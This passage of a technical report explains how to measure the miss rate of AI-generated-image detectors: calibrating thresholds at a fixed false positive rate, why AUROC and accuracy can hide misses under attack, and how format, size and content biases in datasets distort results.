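# Measuring the false negative rate of synthetic-image detectors under attack

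## Synthetic-image detectors and the two errors they make

A synthetic-image detector is a program that judges whether an image is real or was produced by a generative model such as Stable Diffusion or Midjourney. Companies such as Hive and Illuminarty sell detectors as a service, and academic groups publish their own. A detector can make two kinds of error, labeling a synthetic image as real or a real image as synthetic. How often each occurs depends on how strictly the operator sets the detector, which images are tested, and whether anyone has tampered with them. In this report, "synthetic" covers only images produced entirely by a model. Detecting photographs that AI has partly repainted is a separate problem.

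People are poor at spotting synthetic images, and their accuracy falls as the generators improve. Das, in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that US adults identify images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, report an online quiz run by Microsoft researchers in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements and 62% were right. The other reason to use automated detectors is the volume of images. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated Image Detection*, a comparison of nine detectors, cite an estimate that the social network X publishes roughly 3,000 images a second.

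### From image to verdict

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, a benchmark of images altered to fool detectors, describe the process in a form that fits most current systems. An image x is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. A function f turns the image into a score f(x), also between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the image is synthetic. A fixed threshold τ then turns the score into a verdict:

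- synthetic, if f(x) ≥ τ
- real, if f(x) < τ

The verdict depends only on which side of the threshold τ the score falls, so with τ at 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same verdict. A score of 0.7 means that about seven in ten such images are synthetic only if someone has checked the scores against known cases. The operator can move the threshold without retraining the detector, usually after looking at how many real images the detector would flag.

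A passive detector bases its score on traces that the generator left by accident. Its developer collects real and synthetic images, extracts features from them and trains a classifier to separate the two groups. UnivCLIP, one of the passive detectors that Guo and colleagues tested, takes its features from CLIP, a large pretrained model of images and text, and adds a single linear layer. FreqDetect converts the image to greyscale and analyses its frequency spectrum. DE-FAKE uses a caption along with the image, on the theory that a synthetic image closely matches its prompt while a photograph contains many details that its caption leaves out.

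A watermark detector looks for a signal that the generator deliberately embedded in the image. The signal can go into the random noise from which generation starts, the generator's parameters, or the pixels of the finished image. A decoder later tries to recover the signal, and the detector labels the image synthetic if the result matches the expected pattern closely enough. *LAID* (2025), a paper on lightweight passive detection, groups watermarks with fingerprints and metadata as "active" methods and notes that these typically require changes to the generator.

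A watermark detector tests for one particular mark, so it misses every synthetic image without that mark. On unaltered images, Guo and colleagues found miss rates of 0% for three watermark detectors and 1% for the fourth, but every synthetic image in that part of the test carried the mark. If only half the synthetic images in circulation carried it, a detector that caught every marked image would still miss the other half. Guo and colleagues recommend watermark detectors wherever they apply, but accept that passive detectors remain necessary for older images and for generators whose operators leave the watermark out.

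### Counting the errors

Sorting a test's results by what each image was, and what the detector made of it, gives four counts. True positives (TP) are synthetic images caught, and false negatives (FN) are synthetic images missed. False positives (FP) are real images flagged, and true negatives (TN) are real images passed. The basic rates follow:

- false negative rate, or miss rate: FNR = FN / (TP + FN)
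- true positive rate, or recall: TPR = TP / (TP + FN) = 1 − FNR
- false positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN)
- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)

Suppose a test contains 1,000 synthetic and 1,000 real images. The detector misses 50 of the synthetic images and wrongly flags 10 of the real ones. After someone alters the synthetic images, the same detector at the same threshold misses 400 of them.

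| | Synthetic images missed | Real images flagged | FNR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alteration | 50 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 5% | 1% | 97% |
| After alteration | 400 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 40% | 1% | 79.5% |

Misses have gone up eightfold, and accuracy still stands at a figure that many readers would take for a decent detector. The arithmetic is simple. When half the test images are synthetic, accuracy equals 1 − (FNR + FPR)/2, so every extra point of FNR costs only half a point of accuracy. In general, with a share p of synthetic images,

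accuracy = 1 − p × FNR − (1 − p) × FPR.

If only one image in ten were synthetic, the detector in the lower row would have an accuracy of 95.1%, and a program that called every image real would reach 90%. FNR and FPR do not depend on the proportion of synthetic images, because each is calculated from only one kind of image.

Guo and colleagues found the same effect in commercial products. Hive's detector made no mistakes on 100 synthetic and 100 real images. After they added random noise to all 200, it missed 23 synthetic images and flagged no real ones, so its accuracy dropped only to 88%. Noise raised the FNR of Illuminarty's detector from 20% to 86% but lowered its FPR from 20% to zero, so the FPR alone would have suggested an improvement. The noise most likely lowered nearly all the scores, including those of real images.

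### The ROC curve and AUROC

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. For example, suppose three synthetic images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three real ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.65, the detector flags no real images but misses the synthetic image at 0.4. At 0.35, it catches all three synthetic images but also flags the real image at 0.6. Each threshold, with the FPR and FNR it produces, is an operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all the operating points, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. A good detector's curve climbs steeply at the left edge because, as the threshold falls, the detector catches most synthetic images before it starts to flag real ones.

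The area under this curve, AUROC, condenses it into one number, and that number has a direct meaning:

AUROC = P(score of a random synthetic image > score of a random real image),

with ties counting half. In the six-image example there are nine pairs of one synthetic and one real image. The synthetic image scores higher in eight of them, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 means random ordering. At 0 the order is exactly backwards, with every real image scoring above every synthetic one.

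AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it is useful when a researcher does not trust a detector's threshold. Eddoubi and colleagues used it for their attack results because nobody had calibrated the detectors' thresholds for their images. On unaltered images, one of their retrained detectors had an AUROC of 0.84 but an accuracy of 63%, so its scores separated real from synthetic images much better than its threshold did.

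AUROC does not determine a detector's miss rate. Suppose detector A scores 90% of synthetic images above every real image and the other 10% below every real image, while detector B scores 10% of real images above every synthetic image and the other 90% below every synthetic image. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. At a false positive rate of 1%, A misses 10% of synthetic images, but B misses all of them, because any threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of real images lies above every synthetic score. Only A would be useful to a platform that can tolerate few false alarms.

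### Unaltered, processed and attacked images

The clean FNR is the false negative rate on synthetic images left exactly as the generator produced them. Guo and colleagues tested detectors on images from the same sources as the training images, and found clean FNRs between 1% and 5% for UnivCLIP and DE-FAKE, and between 8% and 26% for FreqDetect.

Few images reach a detector in that state, because phones, websites and messaging apps compress, resize and crop them without any intent to deceive. This ordinary processing already lowers detectors' accuracy. On Stable Diffusion images and matching photographs, DE-FAKE's accuracy fell from 94% to 88% under JPEG compression at a quality setting of 40, and to 81% under a Gaussian blur of radius 1. UnivCLIP's fell from 94% to 66% under the same blur. Both detectors' training data included compressed and blurred images.

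Deliberate evasion differs from ordinary image damage because an attacker chooses the change for its effect on the detector's score. To separate the two effects, Eddoubi and colleagues optimised small pixel changes against a group of detectors, then tested the altered images on a detector outside the group. As a control, they added random noise with the same limit on the change to any pixel. Averaged over the held-out detectors, the random noise cut AUROC by 10% to 16% of its original value, depending on the limit, while the optimised changes cut it by 65% to 87%. They also tested one synthetic image that spread on social media in 2023 and briefly affected the stock market. The commercial detector Sightengine labelled the original fake with 70% confidence. After they added noise computed using a different, published detector, Sightengine labelled it real with 91% confidence.

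Ordinary processing and evasion are not always easy to distinguish. JPEG compression is ordinary processing when a newspaper's software applies it, but it becomes evasion when somebody tries one setting after another until the image passes. Guo and colleagues count every alteration of a synthetic image as an attack when they compute FNR, regardless of who might plausibly have made it, so "attack" in a results table can mean anything from a blur to an optimised perturbation. The noise that made Hive miss 23 images was random and not aimed at any particular detector, so an attacker who studied Hive would presumably do better.

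A removal attack changes a synthetic image so that it passes as real, which raises the FNR. A forgery attack changes a real image so that the detector flags it, which raises the FPR. The attacker might do this to discredit a genuine photograph. Guo and colleagues apply both terms to passive detectors too, although a passive detector has no mark to remove or forge.

Causing false negatives can be much easier than causing false positives. Heavy JPEG compression, at quality 20, reduced the accuracy of the watermark detector Stable Signature to 72%, while its FPR stayed near zero. On a test with equal numbers of real and synthetic images, that implies an FNR of about 56%. Compression can destroy a watermark, but it will hardly ever create a valid one in a real photograph by chance. This difference mostly disappears when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. Under that condition, Guo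 and colleagues drove the FNR to 100% for every detector they attacked while changing no pixel value by more than 0.01, and the FPR to 100% with a limit of 0.005.

Results that combine attacks on real and synthetic images need careful interpretation. Eddoubi and colleagues altered both kinds of image, and when they attacked each of seven detectors with full knowledge of it, AUROC fell to 0.00 for five of them. Those five rated nearly every real image as more likely to be synthetic than the synthetic ones. This is strong evidence that the detectors are fragile, but it doesn't measure the FNR under attack, because someone trying to get a synthetic image past a detector has no reason to alter other people's photographs.

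DE-FAKE's false negative rate varied widely across tests. Guo and colleagues trained a version for each of their image sets, and it missed 1% of unaltered images from DALL-E 3 and 5% of those from Stable Diffusion. An attacker who could query the detector up to 10,000 times per image and see its scores raised the rate above 20%. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector raised it to 100% by changing each pixel value by at most 0.003. Most of this variation comes from the threat model, which covers what the attacker knows, how often they may query the detector and how far they may change the image. The threshold was the same in every test, and a stricter one could only have added misses. A false negative rate can be interpreted only alongside its threshold, test images and threat model.

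## Setting the threshold at a fixed false positive rate

Anyone can bring a detector's miss rate down to zero by lowering the threshold until the detector flags every image. A miss rate therefore means little until the tester has fixed how many real images the detector may wrongly flag. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the highest FPR that the detector's user can tolerate.
2. Score a set of real images that played no part in training the detector. This is the calibration set.
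3. Set the threshold so that only the tolerable share of those images scores above it. For an FPR of 1%, that is roughly the 99th percentile of the real scores.
4. Freeze the threshold.
5. Score the unaltered synthetic images to get the clean FNR, and then the attacked ones to get the FNR under attack.

Choosing an FPR means judging how much harm false alarms do compared with missed synthetic images. Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, point out that a newsroom may accept more false alarms so that fewer synthetic images escape review, while a service that authenticates art needs a very low FPR because each false alarm discredits a human artist. The number of images also matters. At an estimated 3,000 images a second on X, an FPR of 1% would produce about 1.3 million false alarms a day even if only half the images were real.

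The calibration images must be new to the detector because a detector tends to give its own training photographs lower scores than new ones. A threshold based on training photographs would be too low. The detector would then flag more real images in use than its operator had planned, and its miss rate would be lower than at the planned false positive rate.

Freezing the threshold before the attack matches deployment, where an operator sets the threshold and an attacker then tries to evade it. Attacking synthetic images does not change the scores of real images, so the FPR stays the same and the attack affects only the FNR.

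### The finite-sample rule

With a limited number of real images, the plain percentile gives a threshold that is slightly too low. Mu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, use a rule that corrects for this. Let n be the number of calibration images and ρ the tolerable FPR. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position

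k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ρ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold sits just above that score, so the detector flags only images that score higher. Mu and colleagues calibrated with n = 5,000 and ρ = 5%. Since 5,001 × 0.95 = 4,750.95, their threshold is the 4,751st score from the bottom, and 249 calibration images lie above it.

The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next real image that the detector will meet. Suppose that this image comes from the same source as the calibration images, so that nothing distinguishes it from them in advance. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it lands above the k-th calibration score, and n + 1 − k of the places lie there. The chance of a false alarm is therefore

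(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ ρ,

which comes to 250/5,001, or just under 5%, in this case.

The correction matters most when n is small. With 100 real images and a target of 1%, using the 99th score as the threshold would give a false-alarm chance of 2/101, almost double the target. The rule instead selects the 100th score, the highest, which lowers the chance to 1/101. With fewer than 99 images, k is larger than n, so the rule sets the threshold at infinity and the detector flags nothing. An FPR of 1% therefore needs at least 99 real images, and an FPR of 0.1% at least 999. These are minimums, because the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and a threshold from one small set can miss its target by a wide margin.

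The rule makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but it assumes that future real images resemble the calibration images, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. This condition often fails in practice.

### A worked example with normal curves

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for real images and mean 3 for synthetic images. For an FPR of 1%, the threshold must be 2.33, because 1% of real images score above that point. A quarter of synthetic images score below it, so the clean FNR is 25%.

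An attack lowers the mean synthetic score from 3 to 2. The threshold stays at 2.33, so 63% of the synthetic images now score below it.

These figures follow from three formulas. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z, and μ for the mean synthetic score:

- threshold: τ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)
- miss rate: FNR = Φ(τ − μ)
- AUROC = Φ(μ / √2)

The √2 is the standard deviation of the difference between one synthetic score and one real score.

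| Chosen FPR | Threshold | FNR before attack (μ = 3) | FNR under attack (μ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 54% | 86% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 25% | 63% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 9% | 36% |

In every row, AUROC falls from 0.98 before the attack to 0.92 after it, which many readers would still call good. The FNR rises by 27 to 38 percentage points, depending on the row. The two measures change so differently because AUROC compares a synthetic image with a typical real one, while a strict threshold compares it with the few real images that look most synthetic. An attack that moderately lowers the scores leaves most synthetic images above the typical photograph but moves many of them below the highest-scoring 1% of photographs.

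The table also shows that raising the allowed FPR from 1% to 5% lowers the FNR by 16 points on unaltered images and 27 points on attacked ones, but allows five times as many false alarms. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the user, so a tester can help by reporting the FNR at several FPRs.

In the same example, resetting the threshold after the attack gives a misleading FNR. Suppose the tester picks the threshold with the best accuracy on a test set of real and attacked images. That threshold is 1.0, halfway between the two means, and it gives an FNR of 16%. The attacked images then appear to escape detection less often than the unaltered ones did at the calibrated threshold, where the FNR was 25%. But the lower threshold also raises the FPR from 1% to 16%. Lowering the threshold only far enough to bring the FNR back to 25% would still raise the FPR to 9%.

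### What each metric hides

Researchers report detector performance in several ways, and how severe the same attack looks depends on the metric. The table below applies six metrics to the normal-curve example, with equal numbers of real and synthetic images. Balanced accuracy and F1 need a threshold, so the table uses 1.5 for both, the value that gives the best balanced accuracy before the attack.

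| Metric | Before | After | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.92 | Misses at the low FPRs that users need |
| Average precision | 0.98 | 0.92 | The same, and the effect of the test's mix of images |
| Equal error rate | 7% | 16% | That the threshold moved after the attack |
| Balanced accuracy | 93% | 81% | Which of the two errors grew |
| F1 | 0.93 | 0.79 | How many real images the detector passes correctly |
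| TPR at 1% FPR | 75% | 37% | Results at other FPRs, and drift in the FPR itself |

A detector that is useless at a low FPR can still have a high AUROC, because FPRs below 1% cover only a hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis.

Average precision (AP) is the precision, or share of flagged images that really are synthetic, averaged over all levels of recall as the threshold falls. It depends on the make-up of the test set. A detector that scores images at random has an AP of about 0.5 when half the images are synthetic and 0.1 when a tenth are. Like AUROC, AP uses only the order of the scores, so detectors with similar APs can perform very differently at a given threshold. In *Penny-Wise and Pound-Foolish in Deepfake Detection*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested eleven detectors on ten public collections, seven of AI-generated images and three of deepfake face videos. Averaged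 over the collections, UnivFD and their own detector, PoundNet, had almost identical APs, 86.09% and 86.14%. Their F1 scores, which depend on the threshold, were 43% and 71%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a single threshold. Wang and colleagues note that some detectors reach high precision and recall only within a narrow range of thresholds. They propose averaging F1 over all thresholds from 0 to 1, arguing that nobody can calibrate a detector for deepfakes not yet seen. This average exposes fragile detectors, but it also depends on how a detector spreads its scores between 0 and 1, which is arbitrary. Stretching the scores without changing their order would change the average but not the pairs of FPR and FNR the detector can achieve. The calibration argument also applies only to methods that need synthetic examples, whereas setting a threshold at a fixed FPR requires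 only real images.

F1 also ignores the real images that a detector correctly passes. When half the test images are synthetic, a program that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67.

Balanced accuracy is the accuracy a detector would have on equal numbers of real and synthetic images, so it cannot show whether the detector is missing more synthetic images or wrongly flagging more real ones. It is also a poor guide for choosing a threshold, as an experiment by Thakur and colleagues illustrates. They trained five detectors on human paintings and on imitations from two older generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. For each detector, they tested 99 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99 on separate validation images and fixed the one with the highest balanced accuracy. The best detector, built on CLIP, then missed 0.3% of new images from the same generators and wrongly flagged 0.3% of human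 paintings.

On 10,000 unattacked images from a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the detector's miss rate was 43%, although AUROC had fallen only from 0.9999 to 0.966. The FPR was 0.2%. Thakur and colleagues were right to lock the threshold, but choosing it by balanced accuracy placed it poorly. When a detector separates the validation images almost perfectly, many thresholds score nearly as well as each other, and the best-scoring one may not give an FPR that a user would choose. A user who could tolerate an FPR of 1% could have set a lower threshold from the human paintings alone, and would probably have caught more of the new images.

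The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where FPR and FNR are equal. In the normal-curve example, that threshold is 1.5 before the attack and 1.0 after it. Recomputing the EER on attacked images therefore resets the threshold, even if the tester did not intend it.

TPR at a fixed FPR avoids most of these problems, but it describes only one point on the curve. It can also seem more reliable than it is. If a tester reads it off the test set's ROC curve at 1% FPR, the FPR is 1% only because the test images determined the threshold. A threshold fixed earlier on other real images might have given an FPR of 0.5% or 3% on the test set. The tester should therefore report both the target FPR and the FPR measured on the test images.

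### REALIS and the default threshold of 0.5

Many detectors give scores between 0 and 1, and 0.5 is the obvious threshold. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 1.43 million real and synthetic images with a benchmark built on it, provides the largest body of recent evidence on how detectors perform at that threshold.

The synthetic images come from 42 text-to-image generators, 33 of them open and nine proprietary. Gushchin and colleagues started with 13 million images from the web and kept 2.9 million after removing duplicates, watermarked pictures and poor-quality files. A vision-language model described each remaining image, and a language model condensed the description into a prompt of about 35 to 50 words. Three or four randomly chosen generators then each produced an image from the prompt. Each real image therefore had synthetic counterparts with the same subject,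 so a detector could not identify fakes by their subject matter. The team also applied the same limits on brightness, complexity and quality to real and synthetic images, because a detector can use any systematic difference between them as a shortcut, as happens with format bias.

The dataset has training, validation and test sets, plus a harder set called REALIS-Expert, with about 130,000 images. Its synthetic images come from 16 generators, including all nine proprietary ones. The team found hard images by looking for features that are about equally common in real and synthetic images. They did not select images based on current detectors' errors, because the set would then mostly reflect those detectors' weaknesses.

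The validation, test and Expert sets also include a processed copy of each image, made by chaining transformations from eleven groups at five levels of strength. The 35 transformations include blur, noise, cropping, JPEG and neural-network compression, invisible watermarks and a few adversarial perturbations. The perturbations target general-purpose image models, and none is optimised against the detector under test. The processed results therefore mainly measure how well detectors withstand processing that isn't aimed at them, and an attacker targeting one detector could degrade its performance more.

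Gushchin and colleagues compared published detectors as released, the same detectors retrained on REALIS, and vision-language models not trained specifically for the task. Their main metric was AUROC. On the processed versions of the open-generator images in the Expert set, the best conventional detector as released scored 0.550, close to guessing, and the best retrained one scored 0.752.

They also scored the retrained detectors at the default threshold. The table gives averages over detectors and generators, with recall converted to FNR.

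| Unaltered images from | AUROC | FNR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 0.867 | 28% |
| Test set | 0.859 | 31% |
| Expert set, open generators | 0.754 | 52% |
| Expert set, proprietary generators | 0.744 | 58% |

The average FPR was 16% in every set, but individual detectors varied widely. At a threshold of 0.5, DMID, AIDE and LASTED flagged fewer than 1% of real images, while MaskSim flagged 41% to 43% and EFFORT 52% to 59%. One detector may therefore have a lower miss rate than another at 0.5 only because it flags more images of every kind, real or synthetic.

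LASTED had an AUROC of 0.81 on the Expert set but caught only 12% of the synthetic images, because it scored nearly all real and synthetic images below the 0.5 threshold. DMID had the highest AUROC on the Expert set, 0.92. On images from one generator, FLUX.1-dev SRPO, its AUROC was also about 0.92, but it caught only 35%.

The default threshold may not be the only reason for DMID's low recall. In the normal-curve example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 catches 37% of synthetic images at an FPR of 1%, so DMID's result is about what one could expect from that AUROC and a strict threshold. Gushchin and colleagues report recall only at a threshold of 0.5, so we can't tell how many more images DMID would catch if its threshold were lowered to give an FPR of exactly 1%. LASTED's threshold was plainly far too strict for most purposes, since it flagged fewer than 0.05% of real images.

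The F1 scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. On the Expert set, the rankings by F1 and AUROC had a correlation of only 0.35. A program that flags every image gets an F1 of 0.67. EFFORT came second with 0.68, and DMID got only 0.63, although it has the best AUROC and rarely flags a real photograph.

Processing the images affected the two error rates differently depending on the kind of detector. Gushchin and colleagues measured the change at a threshold of 0.5 for ten conventional detectors and four vision-language models. The conventional detectors generally made more errors of both kinds, and JPEG and repeated compression raised their FNR most clearly. Compression by neural networks mainly raised their FPR, and the conventional detectors used as released missed fewer synthetic images after it. For the vision-language models, every group of transformations raised the FPR and lowered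 the FNR. These models became more inclined to call any image synthetic, so their lower FNR did not mean better detection. They also became worse at telling real images from synthetic ones, and the median AUROC over all 18 vision-language models tested fell from 0.625 to 0.538.

### When the real images change

The FPR set by a calibrated threshold holds only for real images like those in the calibration set. Mu and colleagues measured how much it can change with their detector, RACE, which is trained only on photographs and flags images that differ from them. They set the threshold for an FPR of 5% on 5,000 photographs from a mixture of three collections, then applied it to each collection separately and to a fourth that they had not used.

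| Real images | FPR at the threshold meant to give 5% |
|---|---|
| LSUN | 2.15% |
| MS COCO | 3.96% |
| ImageNet | 7.90% |
| Open Images (not used before) | 9.05% |

The simple average FPR for the three familiar collections is 4.7%, so the threshold roughly met its 5% target on the mixture but missed it on each collection. Mu and colleagues describe the rise from ImageNet to Open Images as limited, which is fair, but the FPR on Open Images is almost double the target.

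Such drift also distorts the FNR, since a threshold that allows more false alarms than intended also catches more synthetic images. In the normal-curve example, an increase of 0.3 in the mean score of real images raises the FPR from 5% to 9%. Raising the threshold to bring the FPR back to 5% would increase the clean FNR from 9% to 15% and the FNR under attack from 36% to 48%.

The same problem can arise within a single collection. Gushchin and colleagues sorted the images in the Expert set by an automatic score for how attractive they look. From the least to the most attractive fifth, the FPR rose from 8.8% to 16.0% and the FNR fell from 58.4% to 45.0%, while AUROC hardly changed once they gave each generator equal weight. Attractive images, both real and synthetic, get higher detector scores, so a fixed threshold flags more of them as synthetic. A platform for professional photographers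 would therefore see more false alarms than the average FPR suggests.

In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024), Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues plotted balanced accuracy against the threshold for the best detectors they compared, separately for each collection of real images. For most of the detectors, the curves peaked at different thresholds, so a threshold that suited one collection was poor for another. Only their own detector, which checks how well an image fits a compression model trained on real images, had peaks close together. They averaged each curve over the generators associated with that collection, so some of the difference between the peaks may come from the synthetic images. They also warn that their method may be unreliable on heavily compressed or resized images, which are common on the web.

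These plots also show why tuning the threshold on the test data is a mistake. A tester who picks the threshold at the peak of each curve reports results that no operator could obtain, because an operator does not know in advance which collection or generator the next image will resemble. Using more test sets makes this worse, because the tester can choose a favorable threshold for each one.

The best protection is to collect calibration images from where the detector will be used and apply the same compression and resizing that images undergo there. This step should not include deliberate attacks on synthetic images. If the detector will receive images from several sources, the tester can report the FPR for each source at the frozen threshold, as Mu and colleagues do, so that readers can see which sources miss the target.

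### The case for threshold-free metrics

Given these difficulties, there are good reasons to leave the threshold out. Gushchin and colleagues chose AUROC as their main metric to avoid depending on thresholds that suit particular detectors, and Eddoubi and colleagues used it in their attack tests for a similar reason. An operator can quickly correct a bad threshold, but a detector that ranks images badly needs retraining, so it makes sense to measure the ranking separately. Users also don't all agree on one FPR. AUROC uses every image in the test, while an FNR at an FPR of 0.1% depends on the few highest-scoring real images and can change a good deal if the tester draws a new sample.

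The first of these arguments applies to the default threshold of 0.5, but not to a threshold calibrated on real images, which adapts to whatever scale a detector uses. If someone rescaled all of LASTED's scores to the range from 0 to 0.1, the calibrated threshold would shrink with them and the FNR at an FPR of 1% would stay the same. Disagreement about the right FPR is a reason to report the FNR at several, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The sampling problem is a valid concern, and the remedy is to use more real images and state the uncertainty.

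Another problem with using AUROC alone to test a detector under attack is that the attacker faces one fixed threshold, while AUROC averages over all of them, including many that would flag half of all real photographs. No operator would use those thresholds, but they keep the average up even when an attack has defeated the detector at the thresholds people do use.

AUROC is still worth reporting beside the FNR. The best conventional detector, as released, has an AUROC of 0.55 on the processed Expert images, which is enough to reject it for nearly any use because its scores carry almost no information. The reader still needs the FNR when the AUROC is higher. In the normal-curve example, the attacked detector has an AUROC of 0.92 but misses 36% of synthetic images at an FPR of 5% and 63% at an FPR of 1%.

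## Choosing the real and synthetic test images

A calibrated threshold controls false alarms, but the miss rate still depends on which images the tester collects. If the real and synthetic images differ in anything besides their origin, a detector can tell them apart without detecting any trace of generation, and its measured miss rate will be too low. If the synthetic images are unusually old or deceptive, the miss rate holds only for images of that kind.

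### Format bias

GenImage, a widely used dataset from 2023, pairs 1.3 million photographs with about as many synthetic images from eight generators. The photographs are JPEG files and the synthetic images are PNG files. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves a faint pattern of small blocks, while PNG preserves every pixel exactly. A detector trained on these files can therefore learn to treat signs of JPEG compression as evidence that an image is real.

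*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors do learn this. They found the same kind of mismatch in five other datasets, then trained standard image classifiers on GenImage and compressed the synthetic test images. The classifiers missed far more of the compressed images, even at a JPEG quality of 95, where the change is hardly visible. One classifier, trained on images from the generator BigGAN, classified every synthetic image compressed at that quality as real.

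Compression might have destroyed the traces of generation, so the team also tested photographs of faces stored as PNG files. A classifier trained on Midjourney images wrongly flagged 20% of them as synthetic. It flagged 5% after compression at quality 95 and none at quality 60. Photographs contain no traces of generation, so the compression itself must have made the classifier label them as real.

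The clean FNR on GenImage's own files is too low because a detector can recognize the synthetic images by their PNG format. Saving those images as JPEG removes this cue, and the FNR jumps. A tester may attribute the jump to lost generation traces, when most of it comes from removing the PNG cue.

Other detectors behave similarly. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe the benchmark AIGIBench, for which they trained eleven detectors on images from two older generators and tested them on 25 image sets, some of which contain face swaps. After JPEG compression at quality 50, nine of the eleven caught fewer than 8% of the fakes. The share caught by the detector SAFE fell from 63% to zero, and it flagged no real images. FreqNet flagged 34% of real images before compression and 0.5% afterwards. The fall in false alarms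 fits a compression shortcut, although compression this heavy also removes genuine traces.

Detectors can also use image size as a shortcut. GenImage's synthetic images come in four fixed square sizes, from 128 to 1,024 pixels a side, whereas most of its photographs measure around 450 pixels. The classifiers resize every image to 224 pixels, which leaves traces that depend on the original size. Grommelt and colleagues found that their classifiers more often flagged photographs that were the same size as the training generator's images.

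They then retrained the classifiers on photographs and synthetic images of similar size, all compressed at quality 96. Average accuracy across generators rose from 72% to 83% for one type of classifier and from 74% to 86% for another, even though the training set was three quarters smaller. But classifiers trained on Stable Diffusion images lost about 7 points on images from Wukong, a generator with the same output size, so their earlier score on Wukong had evidently depended partly on size.

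### What re-encoding fixes

The usual remedy is to save all test images, real and synthetic, in the same format at the same quality. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, measured how much this affects detectors that need no classifier training and instead compute a score with an existing model. One such detector compresses and rebuilds the image with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, then measures how far the result differs from the original, on the assumption that synthetic images change less.

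The 1,500 test images came from GenImage. They were 800 photographs and 700 synthetic images, 100 from each of seven generators. The table shows the AUROC of one version of the autoencoder score, before and after Zhou and Wang re-encoded every image at quality 95.

| Test images | No further compression | JPEG 70 | JPEG 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formats | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 |
| All re-encoded first | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.760 |

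In the first row, compression appears to help detection. Zhou and Wang attribute this to format bias, because the photographs were already JPEG-compressed and further compression initially changed them less than it changed the synthetic images. Re-encoding halved the apparent improvement, and most of what remained came from BigGAN. On images without further compression, re-encoding changed the AUROC of each score they tested by at most 0.01. This effect is much smaller than the one Grommelt and colleagues found, probably because a detector that never trained on GenImage could not learn the shortcut in that dataset.

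Image preparation mattered far more. Zhou and Wang either resized each image to 512 pixels on its shorter side or cropped it at its original resolution. With a different network measuring the autoencoder's errors, resizing raised the AUROC for BigGAN from 0.528 to 0.911. For Midjourney, it lowered the AUROC from 0.989 to 0.834. Each figure rests on only 100 synthetic images, but the sampling error of such an AUROC is roughly 0.03, too small to explain these gaps.

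BigGAN images in GenImage are 128 pixels wide, so resizing enlarges them fourfold and makes them very smooth. The score probably reflected that smoothness at least as much as traces of generation. Re-encoding doesn't remove the smoothness, and the AUROC on the resized BigGAN images was still 0.934 afterwards. A tester therefore has to set the resizing and cropping rules before the test and report them with the miss rate.

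Re-encoding also leaves the images with different compression histories. A photograph from the web has usually been through JPEG already, so the tester compresses it a second time, while a PNG from a generator goes through JPEG only once. A second compression leaves traces that a single one does not. Grommelt and colleagues avoided this in their training set by choosing photographs already compressed at quality 96 and compressing only the synthetic images. Testers can also keep both classes uncompressed. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) uses the Synthbuster dataset because both of its classes are uncompressed.

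Removing one difference between real and synthetic images can introduce another. For *AIGI-26*, a benchmark of 253,200 images, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) stripped all metadata and saved every file as JPEG at quality 100. However, they cropped and resized the real images to match the generators' output sizes, and for the widest format they extended the photographs with mirrored and blurred strips at the sides. Guillaro and colleagues describe an earlier dataset in which resizing only the real images created this kind of bias. It is unclear whether detectors rely on it in AIGI-26. This could be tested by resampling the synthetic images as well and checking whether the miss rate changes.

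Finally, one compression setting cannot represent all of them. In *CO-SPY*, Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) compressed each image at a random JPEG quality between 75 and 95. This lowered the average accuracy of two detectors that rely on fine pixel patterns by about 17 points, from 85% on uncompressed images, and that of two detectors that rely on image content by about 2 points. A test on PNG files alone would have overestimated the first pair's accuracy on compressed images.

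### Content, quality and leaks between training and test

Subject matter is another possible shortcut. The standard remedy, which REALIS uses, is to write the generators' prompts from descriptions of the photographs.

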